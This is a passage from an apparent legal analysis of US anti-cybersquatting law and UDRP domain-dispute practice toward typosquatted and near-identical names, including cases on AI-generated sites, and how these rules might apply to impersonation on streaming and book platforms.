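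Judges decide whether a domain name is confusingly similar to a mark mostly by comparing their appearance, sound and meaning. The Ninth Circuit's *Smith v. Airbnb, Inc.* (2026) repeats the court's earlier view that the eight *Sleekcraft* factors are "a poor fit" for this question. Alex Smith, who sold search engine optimization (SEO) to people who list homes on travel sites, registered airbnbseo.com. After Airbnb won the name through the domain industry's own dispute procedure, Smith sued to keep it. Two of the three judges held that, without facts pointing the other way, a domain name that merely adds a descriptive term to a famous mark is confusingly similar to it. They upheld the dismissal of Smith's case without any evidence of what travelers thought. By the same reasoning, the US government could probably have complained about the fake medical journal that put "e-" in front of PubMed.

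The ruling is weaker authority than it looks. It is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and Smith had the burden of proof only because he brought the suit. Judge Miller dissented, arguing that similarity is a question of fact that needed evidence. He cited *Yuga Labs v. Ripps* (2025), in which the same court left for trial whether rrbayc.com was too close to BAYC, short for the Bored Ape Yacht Club series of digital pictures. The added "rr" referred to the defendant, the artist Ryder Ripps, and changed how the name looked and sounded. A misspelling such as "Freidman" gives a defendant less to argue than an added word does, because it has no meaning of its own.

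The timing of a registration can also cause trouble, because appeals courts disagree about what counts as a "registration", as Kahf and Torborg (2023) note in *A Future in Flux*. The courts mainly disagree about whether a renewal or resale counts as a new one, which can decide whether the mark was already distinctive at the time. This should rarely matter for an uploader, who has no reason to imitate a name until people know it.

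### How judges infer bad faith

The statute lists nine factors that a court may consider, and a court may look beyond them. Four of them tend to help an honest registrant: having rights of one's own in the name, using one's legal name or a nickname, having already done genuine business under the name, and making fair or noncommercial use of the mark on the site. The other five tend to count against the defendant:

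- an intent to draw the owner's customers to a site that could harm its goodwill, by confusing them about who is behind it;
- an offer to sell the domain name without having used it, or meant to use it, for genuine business;
- false contact details;
- the registration of multiple names that the person knows resemble other people's marks;
- the distinctiveness and fame of the mark.

The factor on multiple names suits bulk uploading especially well. In an infringement suit over King Lizard Wizard, the uploader's fifty other fake bands would be evidence of intent, but they would not make listeners more likely to confuse this band with King Gizzard. Under the ACPA, a collection of similar names is itself evidence of bad faith, which is the central question. In case C, the misspelled company address, the registrant has no honest connection with the name and has copied the company's style throughout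 the site, so the company would have little difficulty showing bad faith even if the registrant had no other names.

"Profit" covers more than advertising income. Under the Ninth Circuit's commentary for trial judges on *Anti-Cybersquatting (15 U.S.C. § 1125(d))*, it includes using someone's mark in a domain name as leverage in a business dispute. Criticism alone usually falls outside the statute. In the Fifth Circuit case, the defendant, Joseph Maxwell, was an unhappy customer of the builder TrendMaker Homes who posted his complaints at trendmakerhome.com, one letter short of the builder's own address. The court ruled for him because he had no bad-faith intent to profit.

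The statute also has a safe harbor for anyone who believed, on reasonable grounds, that the use was fair or otherwise lawful. Courts apply it "very sparingly", as the Ninth Circuit said when it rejected Smith's reliance on it, but it covers parody, comment and people who did not know of the mark. The parodist in case D would have a fair chance of using it. The second Jane Friedman would hardly need it, because her legal name already weighs in her favor under the factors.

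### Fixed damages and two suits against John Zuccarini

An owner who wins under the ACPA can have the domain name canceled or transferred. Instead of proving losses and profits, the owner can also ask the court for statutory damages of $1,000 to $100,000 per domain name, in the amount it considers just. Even the minimum is at least six times what the fake "Rattlesnake" would have earned the King Lizard Wizard uploader. Unlike the largest awards in trademark law, ACPA damages do not require a counterfeit of a registered mark.

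John Zuccarini, a Pennsylvania man who registered domain names in bulk, lost two of the first cases about misspelled domain names. People who mistyped an address landed on a page of advertisements and had to click through more of them to leave, a trick known as mousetrapping. In the case brought by Joseph Shields, a cartoonist who had published as Joe Cartoon for fifteen years, advertisers paid Zuccarini ten to twenty-five cents a click.

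| | Shields | Electronics Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Real addresses | joecartoon.com | electronicsboutique.com, ebworld.com |
| Zuccarini's versions | joescartoon.com, joecarton.com, joescartons.com, joescartoons.com, cartoonjoe.com | electronicboutique.com, electronicbotique.com, eletronicsboutique.com, ebwold.com, ebworl.com |
| Fixed damages | 5 × $10,000 = $50,000 | 5 × $100,000 = $500,000 |
| Legal fees and costs | $39,109 | about $30,650 |
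| Total | $89,109 | about $530,650 |

Zuccarini appealed, arguing that Congress had meant to stop only people who register a famous name and try to sell it to its owner. The Third Circuit rejected the argument in *Shields v. Zuccarini* (2001). It held that "confusingly similar" naturally covers deliberate misspellings, and the Senate report had given the example of a child who typed "dosney.com" while looking for Disney and got pornography. Zuccarini had admitted that he chose names because people were likely to mistype them, and he had registered thousands, including britineyspears.com and sportillustrated.com.

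Zuccarini argued that the sites were protest pages against cartoons showing cruelty to animals, but he testified that he put the protest up at 3 a.m., hours after receiving Shields's complaint. The trial judge called the explanation "cooked up purely for this suit", and the appeals court agreed. It also upheld the damages of $10,000 per name. Zuccarini had used the names for only about sixty days after the ACPA took effect, but this did not matter because the statute does not tie damages to how long the abuse lasted.

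Electronics Boutique, a chain of stores, won ten times as much per name as the trial court had awarded Shields a few months earlier. Samson explains in *Electronics Boutique Holding Corp. v. Zuccarini* that Zuccarini did not appear, so the judge relied on Zuccarini's testimony from another case. The judge chose the maximum largely because Zuccarini had registered these names after a court in the same district ordered him to stop doing the same to Shields.

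Fixed damages may have frightened Zuccarini less than the table suggests. He testified that he had more than three thousand sites, which together earned between $800,000 and $1 million a year, or at most about $333 each. An award of $10,000 therefore equaled at least thirty years of an average site's income. But Shields could sue over only five of the sites, and Shields's whole judgment came to about a tenth of what Zuccarini made in a year. Zuccarini registered another 1,644 misspellings of famous names between the first injunction in March 2000 and the hearing on damages.

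Dealing with the names in bulk took a public consumer protection agency, the US Federal Trade Commission, which sued Zuccarini in October 2001. According to Pinsent Masons' *Mousetrapping typosquatter stopped by court*, the case covered more than 5,500 copycat names and ended in an order to pay almost $1.9 million. Even so, a Harvard researcher's *Large-Scale Registration of Domains with Typographical Errors* counted more than 8,800 names still registered to Zuccarini or his businesses, and adds that he was reportedly under arrest by September 2003. The record suggests that the ACPA works well for an owner who sues but much less well as a deterrent. An owner with many marks has more power. The *Freenom First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged more than 5,000 domain names confusingly similar to the plaintiffs' marks, which would mean at least $5 million in statutory damages.

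### Suing the name itself

Unlike Zuccarini, some registrants hide, and others live beyond the reach of American courts. In either case, the trademark owner can sue the domain name itself, in what lawyers call an in rem action, or a suit against a thing. An owner who cannot find the registrant must first send notice to the postal and email addresses the registrant gave and publish notice as the court directs.

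The trademark owner files the case in the district of the registrar that sold the name or the registry that manages its ending. Verisign, the registry for .com, is based in Reston, Virginia, so a federal court in that district can hear a case about a .com address registered from Moscow. After receiving a copy of the complaint, the registrar or registry must give the court control of the name and leave it unchanged while the case lasts. The trademark owner can win the name but no money. The registrar or registry is not liable unless it acts in bad faith or with reckless disregard, such as by willfully ignoring a court order.

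A band has no equivalent for a fake artist page. It cannot sue the Spotify page "King Lizard Wizard" itself and win control of it, and it still has to get the platform or distributor to reveal the uploader's identity.

### The rule for living people's names

Personal names had a separate rule from the start. Under the U.S. Code's *Cyberpiracy protections for individuals* (15 U.S.C. § 8131), a living person can sue someone who registers a domain name consisting of that person's name, or one "substantially and confusingly similar", without consent. The name does not have to be a trademark, so an unknown first-time novelist can use this rule. That would close the largest gap in the trademark approach, but the registrant must also have had the specific intent to profit by selling the domain name to the person or to someone else.

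If a stranger registered janefreidman.com and offered to sell it to Friedman for $5,000, she would have a strong case under section 8131. The section would not apply if the stranger instead kept the address and sold generated publishing guides there, although this would probably hurt her more. She would then have to rely on the ACPA's main provision and prove secondary meaning. Section 8131 also protects only the living, so it could not have helped the family of someone like Charlie Kirk, whose fake biography sold well after his murder. Under the section, a court can cancel or transfer the domain name but cannot award the fixed damages.

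Even a prominent person can struggle under the main provision. Vlad Tenev, a founder of the stock-trading company Robinhood, lost a complaint before a domain panel in February 2026 and then went to court over a domain name containing his name. internetcases' *No restraining order in domain name dispute involving Robinhood founder* reports that the judge refused an emergency order because personal names count as descriptive and the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to succeed, but scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction.

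Congress knew in 1999 that its rule for personal names was narrow. It ordered the Secretary of Commerce to study domain names that include another person's name "or a name confusingly similar thereto", including those that could deceive the public or damage a reputation. The rule still covers only people who intend to sell the domain name.

### What counts as a domain name

The ACPA applies only to domain names. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1127, a domain name is a string of letters or numbers "registered with or assigned by any domain name registrar", registry or similar authority as part of an internet address. This definition excludes most of the places where uploaders use near-identical names.

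- An artist page: a Spotify page sits at spotify.com, followed by a string of characters that Spotify assigns. The act's name appears on the page but need not appear in the address at all.
- A byline: "Frank Gioia" is text on an Amazon listing, and no registrar has anything to do with it.
- An app name: the name may appear in the app store's web address, but only after the slash that follows Apple's or Google's domain name.
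- A user handle: the platform hands it out when someone opens an account.

Handles come closest to the definition, since people sign up for them, only one person can hold each one, and squatters trade in them. In 2009 the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued Twitter over an account in his name, but the two sides settled before the court decided who should have it. A court later gave a clearer answer in a dispute over a Facebook page. The Satanic Temple, a religious organization, removed several leaders of its Washington chapter, who kept control of the chapter's page at facebook.com/TheSatanicTempleWashington. The page used the Temple's exact name, so similarity was not in doubt. *Social Media Ownership Disputes, Part I* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the trial judge as saying that the domain name was facebook.com and that the court "declines to stretch the ACPA" to the part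 after the slash.

The Temple appealed, arguing that opening a Facebook account was a kind of registration. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in November 2023 in *United Federation of Churches LLC v. David Johnson*, another unpublished decision. Queer Satanic, a site run by former Temple members, quotes the court as adding that only a domain name's registrant or authorized licensee can be liable for using it. The ACPA is therefore awkward to apply even if a court treats a profile address as a domain name, because the registrant of facebook.com is the company, not the person who runs the page.

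*Athene Annuity v. Athene Group* (2025) shows how much money depends on the definition. Athene, which sells annuities, sued the people behind an app called Athene.Network, who did not appear in court. Its complaint listed 160 web addresses, most of them social media accounts, including misspellings such as "athenenerwork" on TikTok and "anthenenetwork" on Twitter. A magistrate judge recommended fixed damages of $2,030,000, or $100,000 for each of 12 supposed main domains and $10,000 for each of 83 other sites and accounts.

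The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona cut this to $100,000. Of the 160 addresses, 65 did not contain the Athene name or anything like it, and almost all the rest had it only after the slash. One, game.athene.network, was a subdomain, a label added in front of an existing domain name, and could not support a separate award, which left only athene.network. The judge awarded the maximum for that name partly because of the number of accounts, but a defendant who had opened the same accounts without buying a domain name would have owed nothing under the ACPA.

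Athene still got an order covering the accounts, because its ordinary trademark claim did not depend on the definition of a domain name. The judge gave the defendants, who had already ignored the lawsuit, thirty days to transfer or disable the accounts, but would not order the platforms to act because they were not parties.

Courts have disagreed about whether the statute covers social media accounts. In *Kennedy v. Lee* (2022), a U.S. District Court in Hawaii granted a woman partial judgment for cybersquatting over both domain names and social media accounts that used her name. The two domain names, reneaukennedy.com and drreneaukennedy.com, would have given her a cybersquatting claim without the accounts. Goldman, a law professor who has followed these cases for years, considers the question settled and blames recent errors on courts that hear only one side. In *ACPA Doesn't Apply to Vanity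 URLs* (2025), he writes that "Congress was clear" in leaving out handles, and the statute's text seems to support him.

Kahf and Torborg accept this limit in the law but think it is a mistake. They write that the ACPA "lacks teeth to keep up with Web 2.0" and want Congress to amend it. For now, someone with a complaint about a handle depends largely on the platform's own rules. JIPEL's *Username Squatting and Reverse Username Hijacking on Twitter* found that Twitter's policy resembled the ACPA but left users little room to appeal. Of the four test cases, the ACPA clearly covers only C, unless the uploader in A or B also buys a web address to promote the songs or books.

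### The Doppelganger seizures

In September 2024 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 domain names that Russian companies had used in a propaganda campaign known as Doppelganger. The Russian presidential administration directed the companies. Some of the names were for media brands that the campaign had invented, such as Recent Reliable News. Others copied the domain name of a real newspaper or broadcaster and changed only the ending, as washingtonpost.pm and foxnews.cx did.

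An FBI agent described the copies in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). The fake *Washington Post* used the newspaper's layout and logo, and credited its articles to real *Post* journalists, with their photographs. Links elsewhere on the page led back to the real site. Only links to particular articles worked. Anyone who typed the bare address saw a blank or error page, so a newspaper that checked the address could have concluded that nothing was there. Fake social media profiles spread the article links, and the campaign also bought advertisements, some made with AI.

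The agent called the names "cybersquatted", but the ACPA, which gives mark owners a civil claim and has no criminal penalties, played no part in the seizure. The main legal ground was money laundering. People abroad had sent money to American registrars for the benefit of individuals and companies under US sanctions, and the domain names were property involved in that crime. The affidavit cites criminal trademark law as "a secondary basis", and only for some of the 32 names.

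That secondary ground was trafficking in counterfeit goods or services under 18 U.S.C. § 2320. As with the fixed awards for counterfeits in civil trademark suits, the mark must be a near-exact copy of a registered one, and the trafficker must use it for the kind of goods or services that the registration covers. The *Post*'s registered logo on a page of fake news met that test. Recent Reliable News did not imitate anyone's mark, so the government needed the sanctions argument to seize that kind of address.

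The government could move faster than a private owner. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *When DOJ Comes for Your Domain*, the government obtained the warrant under seal, without notifying the sites' operators, and seized all 32 domain names in one operation. But few uploaders of fake songs or books are under sanctions, so prosecutors would usually have only the narrower trademark ground. A site called the Washington Daily Post, with its own logo, would probably have escaped the counterfeiting charge, and The Washington Post would have had to sue under the ACPA over the site's address.

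## How domain dispute panels treat misspelled names

A trademark owner who finds a misspelled version of the mark in someone else's web address rarely needs to sue. The owner can complain under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), a private procedure in which a panel of one or three outside experts decides whether the registrant keeps the address. Airbnb won airbnbseo.com this way before Alex Smith took the dispute to court. Panels have probably compared more near-identical names than American judges have. Their procedure does not cover song pages or bylines, but some of their reasoning might apply there.

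### A promise in the registration contract

The UDRP binds domain owners by contract. ICANN, the California organization that oversees endings such as .com, approved the policy in October 1999 on the recommendation of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. According to the law blog NIPC Branding's *Domain Names*, ICANN required registrars to include the policy in their customer agreements. The policy's opening paragraph, reprinted in CIIDRC's *Improving Your Game* (2022), makes it part of the customer's registration agreement. Anyone who buys a .com address therefore agrees in advance to answer a complaint from any trademark owner, including one in another country.

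The complainant has to prove three things:

1. the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights;
2. the registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the domain name;
3. the registrant registered the domain name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The third point asks for more than the ACPA does, since bad-faith registration alone can violate that statute.

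A 2025 case over lmagination.com, which starts with a lowercase "l" instead of an "i", went through the usual steps. The Imagination Group, a British design agency founded in 1978, owns imagination.com. Someone registered the lookalike in February 2025 and on the same day used an email account at that address to phish one of the agency's clients, posing as a trusted sender to defraud them. DomainGang's *lmagination.com* reprints the decision. The agency filed its complaint with WIPO on September 1. WIPO asked the registrar the next day who held the address, and two days later the registrar provided the name and contact details that "Domain Admin" had concealed. The registrant had twenty days to respond and did not. On October 8, WIPO appointed a single panelist, who ordered the transfer on October 10, 39 days after the filing. Such cases typically take about two months, according to GigaLaw's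 *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*.

Each side normally gets one written submission, and neither can force the other to produce documents. A registrant who doesn't respond does not automatically lose, because the panelist still weighs the complainant's evidence. But because it is hard to prove that a stranger has no legitimate interest in a name, the complainant only has to make a plausible case that the registrant has none. The registrant then has to produce evidence or lose on that point.

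The complainant pays for the procedure. WIPO has long charged $1,500 for a single panelist to decide a complaint about one to five domain names, and more for larger complaints. A successful complainant can only have the domain name transferred or cancelled. The panel cannot award damages or legal costs, or stop the registrant from buying another misspelled name. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the order so that the registrant can sue. A court that hears the dispute decides it afresh under national law, as WIPO acknowledges.

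WIPO, the busiest of the five organizations that hear these complaints, handled a record 6,282 domain name cases in 2025, slightly more than the 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to the trade news site Domain Name Wire. Some of these cases fall under similar policies for country endings. Complainants won 80% of the cases, panels denied 5%, and the parties settled the other 15% before a decision, so complainants won about 94% of the cases that panels decided. That rate is a poor guide to how a doubtful complaint would do, because trademark owners choose which addresses to fight over, and registrants like the one behind lmagination.com don't defend themselves.

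### Comparing the two names

Panels are not bound by precedent, but WIPO publishes a guide to the views most of them share. WIPO (2026) released the current version, Overview 3.1, in February. It keeps the main positions of version 3.0, which the 2025 decisions discussed here cite.

At the first step, the panelist compares the trademark with the domain name to see whether the mark is recognizable in it. WIPO distinguishes this test from likelihood of confusion in trademark law. The panelist ignores what the two parties sell, where they are, how strong the mark is, and the ".com". The complainant doesn't need a survey or proof that a customer was confused. The website's content usually doesn't matter at this step either, although some panels look at it to confirm that the registrant had the complainant in mind. The test can be this simple because it only decides whether the complaint can go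 forward.

Panels almost always find a misspelled domain name confusingly similar to the name it imitates. WIPO treats common, obvious or deliberate misspellings this way, and its examples include most of the tricks that uploaders use on band and author names. Panels took all the addresses below away from their registrants.

| Change | Disputed address | Real name |
|---|---|---|
| "rn" in place of "m" | arnerisure.com | Amerisure |
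| Zero in place of "o" | halliburt0n.com | Halliburton |
| "i" without its dot | sıemens.com | Siemens |
| Neighboring key | facenook.top | Facebook |
| Doubled letter | sodexxo.net | Sodexo |
| Letters in the wrong order | genyzme.com | Genzyme |

The Overview also covers added words and "plays on the mark", such as abbreviations of the mark or combinations of its parts. The impostor band's name, King Lizard Wizard, is a combination of this kind.

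Later in the case, panels normally also infer from the misspelling that the registrant meant to mislead people looking for the complainant, especially if the website supports that inference. This is how Leonardo Interactive, an Australian company that runs the image generator Leonardo.Ai, won leonadoai.com, which lacks the "r" in "Leonardo". The registrant bought the address in August 2023, two weeks after the company applied for its trademark and eight months before the Australian office registered it. By December the address led to a page headed "Unleash your Creativity with power of Leonardo Ai", with links to the company's real site. The registrant apologized by email and said that the page belonged to a blogger who wrote about AI tools and meant no harm. The panelist ordered the transfer in March 2025 because the blogger had not clearly answered the charge of impersonation and the misspelling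 supported it.

The evidence in that case was weaker than in the phishing case because the links sent visitors to the company itself. A blogger with a lawyer might have argued that point more strongly. The dropped letter was easy to miss, though. *LeonardoAI.com*, an article on the domain-name site DomainGang, uses the correct spelling in its headline and gives a registration date of 2017, although the decision printed below the headline concerns leonadoai.com.

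Some owners of near-identical addresses keep them. A company trading as TireChain.com failed to get tirechian.com, and WIPO lists the case among those about weak kinds of trademark registration. Greenvelope failed to get greenenvelope.com, which WIPO lists among cases where the registration of the address came before the complainant's mark. A complainant can rarely show bad faith then, because the registrant could not have had the mark in mind. In 2025 Fareportal complained about fareporto.com, and Internet Commerce Association's *‘Outright Lies, False Identity, and False Evidence’ Employed in Reverse Hijacking Attempt* summarizes the result as "No Evidence of Targeting". A near match gets a complaint past the first step, but the panel still needs a reason to think the registrant was targeting the complainant.

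### Authors, performers and unregistered names

A complainant can rely on an unregistered mark but must prove secondary meaning, with much the same evidence as in an American court. Social media engagement can now count as evidence. Recognition in one region or niche is enough. The band Cultura Profética won culturaprofetica.com based on unregistered rights, according to WIPO's case list.

If the website or emails show that the registrant was targeting the complainant, a panel can take this as a sign that the name already meant something to the public, which helps prove the mark. Some American courts treat deliberate copying in a similar way. This can help a small band, whose best evidence of its reputation may be the imitation itself.

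For personal names, however, panels also require that the person has used the name in trade to identify goods or services. Fame alone is not enough, nor is having written an article or given a speech. WIPO warns that a site that clearly targets the person may not make up for missing evidence of such use. Julia Roberts, Tom Cruise and the novelist Michael Crichton all won the domains bearing their names. The business executives Meg Whitman and Philippe Dauman lost, as did Vlad Tenev of Robinhood in 2026. Broadly, panels protect people who sell something under their own names, as most performers and many authors do.

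Jane Friedman would probably win a UDRP complaint over janefreidman.com if she documented her long record of selling books and advice under her name. Unlike the American rule for living people's names, the UDRP would not require her to show that the registrant wanted to sell her the address. A first-time novelist with no sales would probably lose, even if the fake site used her photograph.

Celebrities with established businesses have little trouble recovering infringing domain names. WIPO lists the rapper Snoop Dogg and Alexandra Cooper, host of the podcast *Call Her Daddy*, among those who did so in 2025. Cooper's show has more than ten million listeners per episode, so a registrant could hardly argue that the public did not recognize her name.

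Panels leave complicated business or contract disputes to the courts. WIPO's *Nara Aziza Smith v. Vanessa Clarke*, another 2025 case, concerned narasmith.com, the exact name of a social media influencer with more than 11 million followers on TikTok. The panel held that a dispute involving trademark infringement is not automatically outside the UDRP, because infringement and cybersquatting can overlap. Otherwise, a registrant could escape a decision by raising complications that nobody has a chance to challenge. DomainGang's *NaraSmith.com UDRP* reports that the panel saw no credible evidence of genuine use and took the site's disclaimer as confirmation that the registrant knew of Smith. The panel transferred the address to her.

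Overview 3.1 adopts the point about overlap, which matters for impersonation by AI because infringing content and an imitative name usually come together. But a panel cannot conclusively decide whether someone infringed a trademark, and complainants still lose cases that look like business disputes. The economist Pippa Malmgren failed to get pippamalmgren.com in a case that WIPO lists among those too broad for the UDRP.

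### Bad faith and honest registrants

The policy gives four examples of bad faith. The first three are planning to sell the address to the trademark owner, habitually registering names to keep owners from having them, and trying to disrupt a competitor. The fourth is attracting visitors for profit by creating a likelihood of confusion with the complainant's mark. This fourth example raises the trademark question of likely confusion again, but the panelist answers it by looking at the address and the site, without weighing eight factors or waiting for evidence from customers.

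The second Jane Friedman in case D has a direct defense, because a registrant has a legitimate interest in the name she is commonly known by, even if it isn't a trademark. According to WIPO, she would need specific evidence, such as a birth certificate, a driver's license or independent articles about her, and panels check whether anything else suggests cybersquatting. An uploader who invents a pen name one letter away from a famous author's would have no such evidence, except perhaps articles the uploader had generated.

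Parodists and critics can rely on noncommercial or fair use, but the result depends on what the panel finds on the site. One panel took wal-martsucks.com from its owner. Other domain owners kept asdasucks.net, aimed at a British supermarket chain, and hairywinston.com, a pun on the jeweler Harry Winston. Panels check that the criticism or humor is not just a pretext for making money from the mark.

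### Websites that AI wrote

Some registrants have argued to panels that software was responsible for a site's content. Meuwissen's *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence* reviews the WIPO decisions involving AI. One concerned bdö.com, which differs from the name of the accounting network BDO only by the two dots over the o. Airo, a tool from the registrar GoDaddy, built the site automatically after the purchase, and the owner could have edited or rejected it. The panel held the registrant responsible for the content regardless of how much they had shaped it. The panel in a case over asuriontech.net reached the same conclusion.

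The AI-generated site at topinsightglobal.com used other people's copyrighted pictures and offered services that competed with the complainant's. The panel did not accept this as genuine business use. Another registrant said that ChatGPT had suggested americanairlinesgroup.com for a group trip. The panel in that case found this hard to believe and added that a chatbot's suggestion does not give anyone rights in a name.

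Registrants whose sites carried AI content did not always lose. The site at startablog123.com had fabricated contact details and AI-written articles under invented bylines, much like the books by the untraceable historian "Blake Whiting". The panel refused to treat it as a genuine business but still denied the complaint on other grounds. Meuwissen concludes that panels care about who is responsible for material rather than who or what wrote it, and the decisions support this. Uploaders remain responsible for AI-generated material, and name holders who complain about it must still prove all three elements.

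A complainant's use of AI can affect the outcome. In a case over upscaleavenues.com, the complainant cited several decisions that did not exist. The panel called AI "the most charitable interpretation" of these citations, denied the complaint and found that the complainant had abused the procedure.

### Many names, one registrant

A trademark owner can challenge hundreds of misspelled domain names in one complaint if the same person holds them all. In late 2025 the insurer Empower filed a single case covering 128 names, 66 ending in .cyou and 62 in .qpon, according to GigaLaw.

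A batch of addresses is often registered under different names, which may not belong to real people. A panel can still hear the complaint as one case if the same person controls the addresses or the websites and joining the cases is fair to everyone. Panels look for shared contact details, servers, page layouts and naming patterns, and for changes that registrants make after they hear of the complaint. In a 2023 case that began with carlscarpaireland.com, the complainants named more than two dozen registrants, and the panel transferred the addresses.

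Several victims can also file a joint complaint if one registrant has harmed them in a similar way. In 2009 five English football clubs, including Fulham, Liverpool and Manchester United, jointly won official-fulham-tickets.com and other addresses from a ticket seller. Filing jointly lets small name holders split the cost of a complaint, which few of them could justify paying alone over a single fake address.

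Earlier losses also count against a registrant. *Cybersquatting*, an article by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, describes a 2026 decision on michelincuisinetaste.com. Michelin had already brought several complaints against the same registrant, so it was impossible to believe that the registrant did not know the mark. The repeated complaints also show that transferring a domain does little to deter someone who can buy another for a few dollars.

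Joining cases has become harder because registrars now hide most registrants' details from the public. The number of addresses in UDRP decisions fell from 16,909 in 2024 to 13,739 in 2025. GigaLaw attributes the drop partly to the hidden details and partly to some unusually large cases in 2024. A complainant learns the registrant's identity once the case begins and may then add that registrant's other addresses, but must first find them.

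### Abusive complaints

Trademark owners sometimes use the UDRP in bad faith to try to take an address from its rightful holder, often because it is short and valuable. Panels call this reverse domain name hijacking. If a panel finds it, the rules require the panel to declare the complaint an abuse. Losing the case is not enough for such a finding. Typical grounds include that the complainant knew the registrant had the address long before the mark existed, gave the panel false evidence, or filed after failing to buy the address. A panel can make the finding even if the registrant does not ask for it.

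A finding of reverse domain name hijacking carries no fine, but many registrants see it as a way to "publicly shame or reprimand" the complainant, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025). One panelist would have ordered the complainant to pay the registrant's legal costs if the rules had allowed it, according to DomainGang's *DrivenData.com complaint backfires with Reverse Domain Name Hijacking finding*. DomainGang's *MagicMen.com UDRP* reports that the owner of magicmen.com had to gather evidence going back to the late 1990s for a case that the panel said "should never have been brought". The Internet Commerce Association's *Filing an Unsatisfactory Complaint Has Consequences* describes how narrow the grounds are for refiling a failed complaint.

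Panels rarely find hijacking. Such findings accompany denied complaints, and panels denied about 5% of WIPO's cases in 2025, or roughly 300, most of them probably without a finding of hijacking. The number of findings may understate the problem, because it leaves out small registrants who give up an address to avoid a dispute.

WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name investors, published a joint review of the UDRP in December 2025. Both endorsed the policy as stable and successful, even though trademark owners file the complaints and the association's members are among those who have to answer them. WIPO says the report's recommendations have wide support and that ICANN could readily adopt them to improve how the procedure runs. The report is meant to guide ICANN's own upcoming review.

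### Song pages and bylines

If the uploader in case A bought kinglizardwizard.com to promote the songs, a panel could probably transfer the address to the band within two months, but the songs would stay on Spotify. In case B, a panel could likewise take away a fake author's website but not the books.

Panels ask whether the real name is recognizable in the imitation, and they may consider search engine results. This comparison would work equally well on a streaming service, and a reviewer could make it in minutes without knowing how many listeners were mistaken. Spotify's search listed King Lizard Wizard directly below King Gizzard, which is fairly plain evidence that the real name is recognizable. "Frank Gioia" is harder because it combines parts of two people's names, and each man could claim only half of it.

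The comparison would also flag more innocent people on a platform than among domain names, because only one person can own a given .com address, while a streaming service can list several acts with the same name and a bookshop several authors. Much more would therefore depend on the second element, whether the uploader has a legitimate reason to use the name.

Panels' methods of inferring bad faith also carry over to artist pages. Panels look for copied logos, layouts and links on a website, and a reviewer could look at an artist page's song titles, cover art, musical style and credits. King Lizard Wizard's credit to the real band's frontman would be hard to explain away. But the blogger in the Leonardo case lost the address partly for lack of a good answer, and a reviewer who drew a similar inference could mistake a tribute band that describes itself badly for an impostor.

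A pattern of imitation would be easier to prove in music than in domain names, because a distributor already knows which tracks came from one account and where it sends the money. A domain panel has to infer common control from servers and page layouts. If several bands found that the same account was imitating them, they would share the kind of grievance that let the football clubs file together.

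Domain owners have to take part in these proceedings because their contract with the registrar requires it, but uploaders have no such contract. An uploader who signs up with a distributor or with Amazon accepts that company's rules, which may well forbid impersonation but do not promise the imitated band a hearing before an outside expert. ICANN could put one clause into every registrar's agreements because registrars need its approval to sell .com addresses. No organization has that power over Spotify, Apple and Amazon, so a similar procedure for platforms would need their consent or a statute.

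The contract also explains why complainants get a registrant's name so quickly. The registrar of lmagination.com disclosed the registrant's name two days after WIPO asked, without a court order, although the name may have been false. A band or author impersonated on a platform usually has to sue to get the impersonator's name.

Transfer makes less sense as a remedy for songs and books than for web addresses. A company that wins a misspelled address can redirect customers who make the typo to the right site. An author has no use for a byline on someone else's book and would only want it removed. A band might want the followers that an impostor's page has collected, but not the songs on it.

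The UDRP is slow even where it applies. The lmagination.com phishing took place on the day the domain was registered, and the agency recovered the address almost eight months later, mostly because it did not file until September. Filing at once would still have taken a month or more. King Lizard Wizard got its tens of thousands of plays in a few weeks, and fans had the tracks removed faster than a typical panel decides a case.

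## The view that people need a legal right in their identity

Trademark law, the ACPA and domain panels protect a name mainly because it tells the public where something comes from, so they usually do little for people the public has never heard of. Performers' unions, record companies and a bipartisan group of senators believe that using a person's voice or face without permission wrongs that person, even if nobody is fooled, and they want the law to protect people on that basis. Senator Chris Coons, the lead sponsor of their bill, the NO FAKES Act, describes it as protecting "what makes us us: our voice and our likeness", according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

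SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, gathered more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter supporting the bill. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the Recording Industry Association of America, the three largest record companies, the American Federation of Musicians, YouTube and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers. The Authors Guild also endorsed the bill, although it would do very little about fake bylines.

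Their argument is strongest where nobody is confused. If an uploader labels a song "AI-generated" and uses a copy of a known singer's voice, listeners know the singer did not perform it. The singer still loses something, because people who want that voice no longer have to hire the singer. A trademark claim against such a song would be hard to win.

### The right of publicity

American law already recognizes a version of this idea in the right of publicity, which is mostly state law. It lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or "other identifying attributes", as *Is This Real?*, a post by the law firm Wiley, puts it. A federal appeals court named the right in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies over the use of baseball players' photographs.

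The leading Supreme Court case on the right of publicity involved no confusion about identity. An Ohio television station filmed Hugo Zacchini's fifteen-second human cannonball act and broadcast all of it on the news. In 1977 the Court held that the First Amendment did not shield the station, because showing the entire act threatened Zacchini's living. In a later case, Samsung ran an advertisement with a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for the show's hostess, Vanna White, but in 1992 the Ninth Circuit let her publicity claim go ahead.

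Courts have also found that a person can remain identifiable after some details are changed, which matters more for near-identical names. A cigarette advertisement showed the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car with its number changed from 11 to 71. In 1974 the Ninth Circuit held that the car's markings could still identify him, though his face was not visible. Wisconsin's highest court let the football player Elroy Hirsch sue over a shaving gel called Crazylegs, his nickname. Johnny Carson won against a company that rented out portable toilets as "Here's Johnny", although it used neither his surname nor his picture.

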